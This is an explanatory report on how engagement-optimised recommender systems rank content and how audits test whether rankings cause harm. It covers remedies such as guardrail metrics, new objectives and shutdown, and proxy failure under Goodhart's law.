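# Guardrail metrics, new objectives and shutdown: reducing the harm done by engagement-optimised recommender systems

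## How a recommender is optimised for engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Social networks, video platforms, shops and streaming services all use them, and a large platform runs several at once, with separate systems for the main feed, comments, suggested accounts, notifications and the video that plays next. Where advertising pays for the service, the operator usually tunes the main feed for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Critics say this favours sensational content (items that hold attention through shock, outrage, fear or titillation more than through what users say they value) and keeps some people on the service for longer than is good for them. Anyone who wants to test that complaint or repair a feed has to examine both the formula and the company routine that favour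 engagement, because a repair to one can leave the other intact.

### From catalogue to feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert group's guide for platforms and lawmakers, divides the recommendation process into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation picks a manageable pool from what remains. Ranking scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the resulting order for other purposes, such as variety.

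The candidate stage exists because the largest catalogues are too big to rank in full. By the 2010s they held hundreds of millions of items, and no ranking model can evaluate all of them each time someone opens an app, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026). A search that needs less computation therefore runs first. On X, formerly Twitter, this search gathers about 1,700 posts per request, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the feed code that the company released in 2025. Some of these posts come from accounts the user follows. To find the others, according to the documentation of X's newer code (X, 2026), one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and a second does the same for every post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

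The ranking model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to take each of a set of actions. X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, and blocking or reporting that author. Meta describes more than 100 prediction models behind Facebook's Feed, which draw on thousands of input signals. The models predict comments, shares and viewing time, as well as whether the user will hide the post or would call it "worth your time" in a survey. Tom Cunningham (2023), in a note on ranking by engagement, lists two simple predictors as the most important in many cases: how often this user has engaged with similar items, and how often other users have engaged with this one. More elaborate models help most when there is little of this history.

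After ranking posts, X lowers the score of an author who already appears in the feed, and Facebook avoids showing several posts in a row from one group or page. Both then insert advertisements.

### The ranking score

Between the predictions and the order stands one short formula. The ranking score is the number by which the system orders items, usually a weighted sum of predicted user actions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

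Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Suppose the platform awards itself w points whenever a user takes an action. The score is then the number of points it can expect, on average, from showing this post to this user. Ranking the feed from highest score to lowest puts the posts with the most expected points where people look first. The weights therefore define the objective by setting how much each action counts.

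Two published sets of engagement weights can be compared. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) uses the 2023 weights from Twitter's first code release: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lower the reply to 5.0. The repost and the like stay at 1 and 0.5, according to The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026). Both formulas contain further terms, which the example below omits.

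The three posts are invented, with probabilities around the averages that Li and Gao's simulated ranker produced for posts about the 2024 American election (roughly 0.24 to 0.28 for a reply, 0.30 to 0.32 for a repost, and 0.47 to 0.49 for a like).

| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, 2023 weights | Score, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative claim about an election | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 4.40 (first) | 1.85 (third) |
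| Explanation of a new voting rule | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 4.28 (second) | 1.90 (second) |
| Funny clip | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.14 (third) | 2.10 (first) |

With the 2023 weights, the provocative claim scores 13.5 × 0.30 + 1.0 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 4.05 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 4.40. With the 2026 weights, the reply term falls to 1.50 and the total to 1.85. The order of the three posts reverses, although the user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both columns. Li and Gao distinguish between estimating how people will react, which is a forecasting task, and setting the worth of each reaction, which is a judgment the platform makes. A more accurate model does not correct a bad judgment and may implement it more efficiently.

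A typical re-weighting changes the order less than the example suggests, because the example's three scores are close together. When Li and Gao applied the 2026 weights to their whole simulated collection, the new order correlated with the old one at 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. A large change in a published weight can therefore leave the feed almost the same, so anyone judging whether a platform has fixed its feed should ask how much the change affected what people see.

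Weights are also misleading on their own, because each action adds its weight times its probability to the score. A heavily weighted action may therefore add little if it is rare. The Space Lab lists a weight of 20 for copying a post's link, forty times the 0.5 for a like. If the chance of a copied link is 1 in 100 and the chance of a like is 1 in 2, the copied link adds 0.20 to the score and the like adds 0.25.

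Some weights are negative. X subtracts points for a predicted block, mute or report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* calls the high weight on predicted negative feedback in the 2023 formula a good feature, because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. "Optimised for engagement" therefore usually means that predicted engagement supplies most, but not all, of the score.

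The ranking also depends on which kinds of engagement the formula rewards. Under the 2023 weights, as Bekavac and Mayer note, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author reacted to it. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful responses because they require reading and writing. Moehring and colleagues are more doubtful, since people also comment on things they dislike and a long comment can be an impulsive rant. On their view, the provocative claim in the table may rank first in the 2023 column because of users who wished they had never seen it. The formula cannot distinguish a pleased reply from an angry one unless the platform adds a term for that.

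Published code is limited evidence of how a recommender is optimised. The 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited lacked the values that X used in production. For example, the code scales down posts from accounts the user does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but the production settings may override it. The August 2026 release did include parameters for weighing the signals, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

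### The company as optimiser

The ranking model learns in a loop, which is what most people mean by "the algorithm". The model shows items, the platform records what users do, and the next version of the model trains on that record.

The company's own testing forms a second loop. Suppose a product team wants to raise the weight on replies from 5 to 6. It first chooses a success metric that the change is meant to raise, such as time spent per user. It then runs a randomised experiment, or A/B test, in which software assigns one random group of users to the new weight and another to the old one. After perhaps two weeks, the team compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything except the weight, so a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change. If the success metric rose, the team gives everyone the new weight; otherwise,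 it drops the idea and tests another.

Repeated over years, this routine is itself a form of optimisation, and it can push a service towards engagement even when the ranking model has a different target. For example, a feed might rank items only by predicted answers to the survey question "Was this worth your time?", while its teams test autoplay, larger thumbnails, more insistent notifications and different mixes of candidates, and keep whatever raises time spent. The service would then be optimised for time spent even though none of its models was trained to increase it.

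Small effects add up over many launches. In a hypothetical year, a platform makes thirty changes, each of which raises time spent by 0.3 per cent and reduces the share of users who call their time well spent by a relative 0.1 per cent. Together, the changes raise time spent by about 9 per cent and reduce that share by about 3 per cent. A 0.1 per cent loss may well be too small to detect in any single test, so each launch looks harmless on its own.

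Cunningham reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1 to 9 per cent higher daily use in the long run than people with chronological feeds, which order posts from followed accounts only by time. They also spend 10 to 99 per cent more time on the platform. These ranges are wide, and Cunningham's note draws partly on his own experience, but the increases help to explain why companies adopted engagement ranking and are slow to abandon it.

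By his account, executives care most about retention, the share of users who keep coming back over a stated period, and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. Companies still give teams short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Engagement is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of what it wants. Retention is itself a doubtful proxy for how well a service serves its users, since people also return to services they cannot stop using.

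### Why engagement

Recommenders are optimised for engagement partly because data on it is plentiful. Few people answer surveys, while everyone who opens a feed produces clicks, pauses and viewing times. Gamba and colleagues summarise the technical case for using these behavioural signals: they are far more numerous than ratings, they avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, and they record what people do. They are also available immediately, so a team can measure how a change affects clicks within days. An effect on sleep or on satisfaction with the service may take months to appear, and may not be measured at all.

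Companies also have a financial reason to optimise for engagement. The more time people spend on a service, the more advertisements it can show them. Moehring and colleagues add that the service also collects more data for targeting those advertisements, which makes the next hour of attention more valuable. They describe product teams that are rewarded for short-term gains in usage and investors who reward large audiences. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2011–2012 shows how hard it is to separate the financial motive from the aim of recommending better videos. Watch time was arguably a better sign that a video matched its title, and more of it also led directly to more advertising.

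Cunningham also attributes platforms' choice to optimise for engagement rather than quality to engineering culture and politics. Predicting engagement is a well-defined problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended and some engineers consider it paternalistic. A platform that openly judges quality also risks being accused of political bias.

Engagement is still a useful signal, and a recommender that ignored what people chose to watch would probably serve them badly. Its weakness is that it records the immediate reaction, so ranking by it rewards whatever looks good at first sight. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by appearance and never by taste. This hardly matters for jokes, but it can matter a great deal for factual claims, because people can make a false claim as intriguing as they like. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people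 engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Moehring and colleagues, who quote him, reject his description of the pattern as natural, because a ranking that rewards engagement also influences what creators make. Either way, users' behaviour can differ from their stated preferences (what they say they want when asked), and the usual formula gives most of its weight to behaviour.

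### Three remedies

The remedies in dispute act on different parts of this machinery.

A guardrail metric is a metric that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, whatever its effect on the success metric. It lets a company keep pursuing engagement within limits, and the natural place to use it is an A/B test. Suppose the team that raised the reply weight also tracks the share of users who report seeing something upsetting, and agrees beforehand to tolerate a rise of at most 0.2 percentage points. If time spent rises by 0.5 per cent but the upsetting share rises by 0.6 points, the team does not ship the change. The tolerated worsening is called the non-inferiority margin, and fixing it before the test stops the team from relaxing the limit after seeing the engagement results.

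Objective redesign changes what the system is trained or weighted to maximise, rather than limiting the side effects of the old target. For example, the platform might lower the weight on replies and add a heavy weight on predicted survey answers. If the formula changes but the teams' success metric does not, each later test in the second loop will favour the variants that bring engagement back, and within a year or two the redesign may have no practical effect.

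Shutdown can mean switching off personalised ranking, which can leave a chronological feed in its place, or the far more severe step of closing the service to some or all users, such as children below a certain age. Switching off personalised ranking removes the ranking score but leaves the rest of the product in place, including its notifications and the teams that test them.

### Exposure and harm

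The right remedy for a feed depends on what has gone wrong in it, and two problems are easy to confuse. Moehring and colleagues distinguish harmful content, where the recommender shows someone a damaging item, such as an inducement to self-harm, from harmful usage, where the total effect is bad although no single item is objectionable, as with compulsive use, lost sleep and lower well-being. They also include harmful contact, such as when a system suggests a stranger who then harasses the user, and the spread of misused personal information.

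A platform can use its own logs to count harmful exposures, which are views of items that break a rule or that raters have marked as damaging. Harm to the user is a change in a person's life, which the logs do not record. Either can occur without the other. One person sees a violent clip, scrolls on and is unharmed. Another watches cooking videos until three in the morning every night and fails an exam, with no harmful exposures on the account. The weighted sum scores the three-hundredth video of the night in the same way as the first, and neither a guardrail on violent clips nor a better classifier for graphic content would help the second person.

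## Finding out whether the ranking causes the harm

A harmful item can appear in a feed for reasons other than the ranking. The user may follow the account that posted it, may have searched for it, or may have watched so much similar material that almost any system would offer more. Changing the ranking can remove only the part of the harm that the ranking causes, so anyone fixing a feed needs to know how large that part is. The diagnosis has four steps, in order: naming the harm, choosing a feed to compare with, separating the ranking's effect from the user's own choices, and checking whether the ranking affected the user as well as what they saw. A platform can do most of this with its own A/B tests. Outsiders usually can't run those tests, so most of the methods below are substitutes for them.

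### Naming the harm

A definition of harm is usable if two people can apply it to the same video and get the same result, which is hard to achieve. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran TikTok accounts registered as 13, 16, 19 and 40 years old in France, Italy and Sweden, and collected 36,971 videos. They drew up thirteen categories of harm in line with TikTok's own rules and had native speakers label 300 videos. They then chose the AI model that came closest to those labels and used it to judge a sample of the rest. Even this model's agreement with the human labels was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

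When the accounts only scrolled, the model flagged about 23 per cent of videos in France and 48.6 per cent for the 19-year-old Italian accounts. The Italian figure is less startling given what it includes. Sexually suggestive content was the largest category in every country and age group, and the same total also covers gambling, alcohol and self-harm. A team told to halve that total could do so by demoting swimwear videos while leaving every self-harm video where it was. When Saffari and Pierri corrected for labelling errors, the estimate for 40-year-olds in France rose from below the Italian one to above it.

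### Choosing the comparison feed

A rate of 48.6 per cent is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Within each country the accounts differed mainly in their declared age, so comparing ages is informative. In France an account registered to a 13-year-old received about as much flagged content as one registered to a 40-year-old, so declaring a child's age brought no visible protection there. But the study has no alternative feed, so it cannot show whether TikTok's ranking serves more of this material than another way of choosing videos would.

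What an audit measures depends on what it compares the ranking with. A chronological feed shows what people get from the accounts they chose to follow, so comparing the ranked feed with it shows what the platform's selection adds. Comparing the ranked feed with a random draw from all eligible posts shows whether harmful items appear more often in the ranking than in the available pool. Changing one weight in the ranking isolates the effect of that weight, but usually only the platform can run this test. On TikTok, the main feed comes almost entirely from recommendations, so a chronological feed is a less natural baseline, and auditors mostly compare test accounts with each other.

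### Separating the ranking from the user's choices

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) illustrates the problem with a shopper who looks at winter gloves, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Counting clicks attributes the visit to the recommender, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had put the recommender's share of site activity at 10 to 30 per cent, probably well above what it caused. The same problem arises with a harmful video, because the viewer might have found it without the recommendation.

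Automated test accounts, or sock puppets, avoid this problem because they have no preferences of their own. The auditor decides what each account watches, so any difference between two accounts with different instructions comes from the platform's response or from chance. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) had 30 new TikTok accounts run a search about loneliness or depression, then scroll through 40 videos a day for a week. Some accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds, some watched mental-health videos for 25 seconds longer than that, and some skipped mental-health videos. The team collected 8,727 videos. Mental-health content made up about 45 per cent of the feed for accounts that watched it longer, 11 to 13 per cent for those that skipped it, and 16 to 20 per cent for those that watched every video for the same time.

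Watch time alone was therefore enough to fill nearly half a feed with one sensitive subject. The amount hardly depended on whether the account had searched for "depression help" or "I feel depressed and lonely". But among the accounts that lingered, those that had asked for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. Potentially harmful videos, some of them about suicide or self-harm, reached every group.

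Jamie and colleagues attribute the 11 to 20 per cent in the other feeds to a lasting effect of the first day's search, but all thirty accounts made such a search, so nobody knows how much mental-health content TikTok would have shown an account that never searched. The model that sorted harmful videos from harmless ones was also checked against just one person's labels for 100 videos, and it scored only about 64 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed videos and false alarms. The gap between 45 and 11 per cent is too wide for moderate labelling error to explain, but the exact share of harmful videos is much less certain.

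Test accounts also behave oddly. Saffari and Pierri's accounts moved on from each video after a second or less, so they showed TikTok almost no interest in anything. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes the simulated behaviour in such audits as often artificial, and found the results hard to reproduce and quick to go out of date. A large sample does not identify the cause either. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 accounts, which first watched either Democratic or Republican videos, and collected more than 280,000 recommendations. The Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs. Likes, views and similar figures did not explain the gap, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether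 TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else produced it.

Counterfactual bots replace the auditor's invented viewer with a real one. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They picked 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all of them. One bot then went on to the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed a rule: click the top "up next" video, a random video in the sidebar, or a random one on the homepage. The team scored every video for partisanship by its channel and subtracted:

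effect of the person's choices = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The gap was positive under all three rules, with baseline values of 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for the sidebar, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08. It was small for centrists and widened with the amount of far-right video in the history. In a further experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

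This is good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommender was pulling people to the far right in the early 2020s, but it does not show that the recommender is harmless in general. The experiment covers political videos on desktop computers after YouTube's changes of 2019, and it did not measure self-harm content or compulsive viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compared a bot that took whatever the recommender offered with one that imitated a real person choosing among recommendations, searches and subscriptions. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, cite an estimate that recommendations account for 70 per cent of the time people spend on YouTube, so the imitating bot was replaying choices that the recommender had helped to form.

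Newer work on YouTube concerns violent, sexual and hateful videos more than partisan ones. Li and colleagues gave simulated viewers viewing histories in which 0, 25 or 50 per cent of the videos were harmful, and followed them through 30 rounds of recommendations. In one of the unmodified feeds they report, the harmful share rose slightly, by 0.6 percentage points.

Donated data come from people who request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. They show what real users saw and did, over longer periods than most audits cover. The weakness is that the people who donate may not be typical users. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users who had filled in a survey. Of these, 430 signed up and 203 then dropped out, which leaves at most 227 donors, or one in seven of those invited. A donated log also doesn't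 show the feed that the same person would have had under another ranking, so on its own it cannot isolate the ranking's effect.

### Two feeds for the same person

A paired-feed audit supplies that missing feed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking had ready for each person, while the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order. The study therefore compares two feeds for the same person, on the same day and with the same followed accounts.

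The table gives the engagement feed's average minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Rating by participants | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
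| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's selection across all tweets, and preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets. The audit therefore supports the complaint that Twitter's ranking showed people angry political posts they would rather not have seen, but it does not show that people disliked the ranked feed as a whole.

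Milli and colleagues also simulated a remedy by re-ranking each person's twenty or so tweets according to stated preference. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more of it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want it, then kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, including their attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. For example, a Democrat's feed would lose tweets by Republicans insulting Democrats but keep those by Democrats insulting Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement feed.

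Milli and colleagues got better results from a variant that put the less hostile tweet first when tweets tied on stated preference. This greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions drew on a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of them already picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result. Anyone who judges such a redesign by the total share of hostile posts should split that total by target before calling it a success.

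In the paired design, a ranked feed can include accounts the user does not follow but the chronological feed cannot, so the differences in the table may come partly from which posts were available to each feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoid this problem by examining which posts from followed accounts reached the "For You" feed. Their 715 American users, recruited in autumn 2024, had stated their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and a language model identified the values expressed in each post. Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted were negatively correlated with users' own values, at −0.15.

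The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the cause is the heavy weight the ranking gives to replies. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less, and those Democrats replied to tended to go against their values. A ranking that counts an angry rebuttal as interest would then show people more posts they want to rebut. This explanation fits the ranking formula, but replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, perhaps 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. The data also predate X's cut to the weight of replies in August 2026.

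### From the feed to the person

All of these studies measure what people saw, and Milli and colleagues also measured how each tweet made them feel at that moment. They don't show whether the feeling lasts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested this with two altered versions of YouTube's recommendations. After each video, one version offered mostly videos from the same political side, and the other offered an equal mix. People chose up to five videos in a sitting. The slanted version had only limited effects on their political attitudes, even though it changed which videos they could choose from.

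Five videos is very little exposure, so the experiment cannot rule out a slow effect over years. But it does show that a skewed feed is not proof that viewers have changed their minds. Browser extensions now allow outsiders to run longer tests on live platforms. In one such experiment on X, described in The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, software removed hostile political posts for some participants and promoted them for others.

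### The dispute over mental health

The argument about mental health also depends on showing that exposure has an effect. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that engagement ranking does damage. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system trained on behaviour learns mainly from those reactions. Among teenagers they include envy and the fear of not measuring up. A girl who lingers over pictures of idealised bodies is shown more of them, compares herself with them more often and likes her own body less. Lerman cites meta-analyses that consistently find poorer mental health among heavier users of digital platforms, and companies' internal research suggesting that many users feel worse about themselves after use. She acknowledges that the causal effect is still disputed.

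Heavy use and distress may be correlated because use causes distress, because distress drives people to their phones, or because trouble at home causes both. Jamie and colleagues' test accounts illustrate the second possibility. If people in distress linger on mental-health videos, as some of those accounts did, their feeds will be more distressing than other people's, and a survey will find the correlation even if the videos affect nobody.

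Internal company research has a similar limit when it relies on asking users how the service makes them feel. The answers are useful, but without a comparison group researchers cannot separate the effect of the app from the effect of a bad week. Companies are better placed than anyone else to do this, because they could survey both groups of an A/B test about their well-being months later.

Experiments can show the direction of cause, but so far they have revealed more about moods, or the effects of whole services, than about how a ranking affects mental health. Milli and colleagues recorded passing emotional reactions to single tweets, which are very different from an anxiety disorder. Deactivation experiments, in which people leave a platform for some weeks, come closer to measuring mental health, but they remove friends' posts and notifications along with the ranking.

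Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, is one of the more sceptical researchers. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece against that year's verdicts over Meta and YouTube, quotes her at length. She reports the objections to calling heavy use an addiction: the research relies on self-reports, findings have not replicated, and many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they had problems before. She thinks a small number of people are seriously impaired by their use and cannot stop, and that "addiction" may be the right word for them but not for the vast majority. She does not think this excuses the companies, and argues that a precise claim about the people who are badly affected makes a stronger case for changing the design than a vague one about everybody.

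The TikTok survey behind the donated data classed 27 per cent of its participants as highly likely to be addicted, which is hard to reconcile with "a small number". Much of the gap may come from how addiction is measured. A high score on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean that someone is losing sleep, grades or friends and can't stop, so a platform that tracks "problematic use" has to decide whether it is counting high scores or that kind of harm.

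Some of the disagreement arises because an average can hide serious harm to a minority of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a ranking lowers the well-being of 2 users in 100 by a full standard deviation and does not affect the other 98. The average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, and one with 2,000 people would most likely find no effect. The sceptics' claim that the typical teenager is unharmed and the critics' claim that the ranking injures large numbers of people would then both be true, because 2 per cent of users on a platform with a hundred million is two million people.

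Lerman's other reason to distrust null results is that some effects are collective, and an experiment that changes one pupil's feed does not change what her classmates see and post. An experiment could therefore miss a real effect, but this is not evidence that one exists.

The strong claim that engagement ranking has caused a general decline in young people's mental health is therefore unproven. An operator can still act on a narrower finding before the dispute is settled. For example, it can measure how quickly a feed fills with distress content for someone who lingers on such content, and limit that exposure. To claim afterwards that users are better off, it would also have to measure their wellbeing.

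### Which finding supports which claim

| Finding | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saffari and Pierri: in France, about 23 per cent of TikTok videos flagged at every registered age | Declaring a child's age brought no visible protection there | Whether another ranking would show less |
| Jamie and colleagues: mental-health content at 45 per cent of the feed after lingering, 11 to 20 per cent otherwise | TikTok's feed responds strongly to watch time on a sensitive subject | Whether the videos harm those who watch them |
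| Ibrahim and colleagues: Republican test accounts got about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side | TikTok's recommendations were politically lopsided in the 2024 campaign | Whether the ranking or the supply of videos was the cause |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues: rule-following bots saw less partisan videos than the real viewers | YouTube's recommender was not pushing far-right viewers further right | Other harms, mobile use, and viewing with no recommender at all |
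| Milli and colleagues: more anger and hostility than in the chronological feed | Twitter's selection added divisive tweets beyond users' choice of accounts | Lasting effects on readers |
| Milli and colleagues: political tweets less wanted (−0.18), all tweets slightly more wanted (+0.06) | Engagement was a poor proxy for what users wanted from political content | Whether users would be happier with a chronological feed |
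| Milli and colleagues: less hostility under stated-preference ranking, mostly towards the reader's own side | Asking users changes the feed, and can favour their own side | The result with a full pool of candidates |
| Epstein and colleagues: promoted posts ran against users' stated values (−0.15) | The mismatch arises even among posts from followed accounts | Whether replies cause it |
| *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*: a slanted session hardly moved attitudes | A change in exposure need not change the user | The effect of years of use |
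| Meta-analyses cited by Lerman: heavier use goes with poorer mental health | The two occur together | Which causes which, and how much is due to the ranking |

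## What happens when the same metric is optimised harder

Most of the audits above measure a platform at one point in time, but the platform keeps launching changes that raise its success metric. How well a proxy works depends on how hard the platform optimises it. Engagement may track what people value fairly well while a team is removing dull posts, but do so poorly after a hundred more launches.

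The general warning is Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it, and notes that the law had no mathematical form until recently. The adage doesn't specify how a measure fails, how soon, or whether it always does.

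### A feed with one dial

Suppose that a share p of a feed is sensational content, and that the ranking controls p. For one day's use:

watch time = 30 + 20p minutes

value to the user = 10 + 10p − 20p²

The numbers are invented and value is in arbitrary points. The platform records watch time but does not see value.

| Sensational share p | Watch time (minutes) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
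| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

A few startling clips liven up the feed, so value rises at first. As p grows, they displace more of what the person came for, and the squared term reduces value. The slope of value is 10 − 40p, so value peaks at p = 0.25. The slope of watch time is 20 everywhere, so a platform that maximises watch time with no other constraint raises p to 1, where people watch for 50 minutes and get no value from it.

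A/B tests that measure only watch time would not show when raising p starts to lower value. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.15 adds one minute of watch time, as does raising it from 0.40 to 0.45, but the first change increases value from 10.8 to 11.05 and the second reduces it from 10.8 to 10.45. A minimum for value would stop the increase in p part-way, and a different objective would lead to a different p, but both require some measurement of value.

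### Noise, extremes and adaptation

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them. A proxy can be a noisy measure of the goal, it can track the goal only within a certain range, it can correlate with the goal without causing it, or people can game it.

Noise in the metric is usually the mildest problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. If value and error both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a video that scores 20 points above average is, on average, worth only 10 points more than average. The platform overrates its top videos, but they are still better than a random pick, and it can correct the overrating by scaling scores back towards the average. Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors turn up regularly, are more dangerous.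 For example, when someone falls asleep with autoplay on, the platform records eight hours of interest in the videos that played. If the tail of the errors is thick enough compared with the tail of value, then among the top-scoring items a higher score goes with a lower value. A platform that selects more strictly for the highest scores shows more items with these errors.

A ranking can also create noise. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists from a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early were easier to see, so they got further ahead. A song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality, measured in a control condition, poorly predicted its popularity.

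In the one-dial feed, watch time and value rise together up to p = 0.25, but above that point value falls while watch time keeps rising. A platform with data only from feeds below that point would see no reason to stop optimising for watch time. Measuring watch time more accurately would not help, because the feed contains no noise. The same rise and fall occurs in the training of language models. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that continued optimisation of one learned score can eventually lower performance on a separate score that stands in for the real goal.

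A less noticeable failure occurs when a metric is correlated with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. A video platform that rewards length may likewise get longer tutorials that contain no more information.

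Creators also respond to the metric, which the one-dial feed leaves out because its supply of posts never changes. In the model from *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators divide their effort between quality and tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Ranking by engagement is the best way to get engagement from a fixed set of posts, but once creators have adapted, it can produce less engagement than ranking directly by quality. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) likewise describes creators shifting towards emotional, sensational and easily shared formats because these are known to draw engagement.

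Gao and colleagues simulated such an adaptation over 20 rounds in six domains, including retail, news and web search. One AI model ranked documents, a statistical model identified the features that distinguished the top 10 per cent, and a second AI model rewrote roughly three in ten of the rest to resemble them. The ranking model stayed the same throughout. By the end, resemblance to the top documents was less strongly correlated with quality, as judged by a third AI model, in all six domains. In web search the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. In the three domains where the team also tested rewriting documents to match random features, the decline was much smaller or disappeared.

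Average quality hardly fell in most domains and rose in retail, so the experiment shows a signal becoming less reliable more than it shows content getting worse. The documents were also competing for a place in AI-written answers, not in a social feed, and the rewriting model was told to preserve the facts, an instruction that creators chasing views do not have. Still, a platform that checked its proxy against user surveys last year has reason to check it again, even if the weights have not changed.

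### What an omitted attribute can cost

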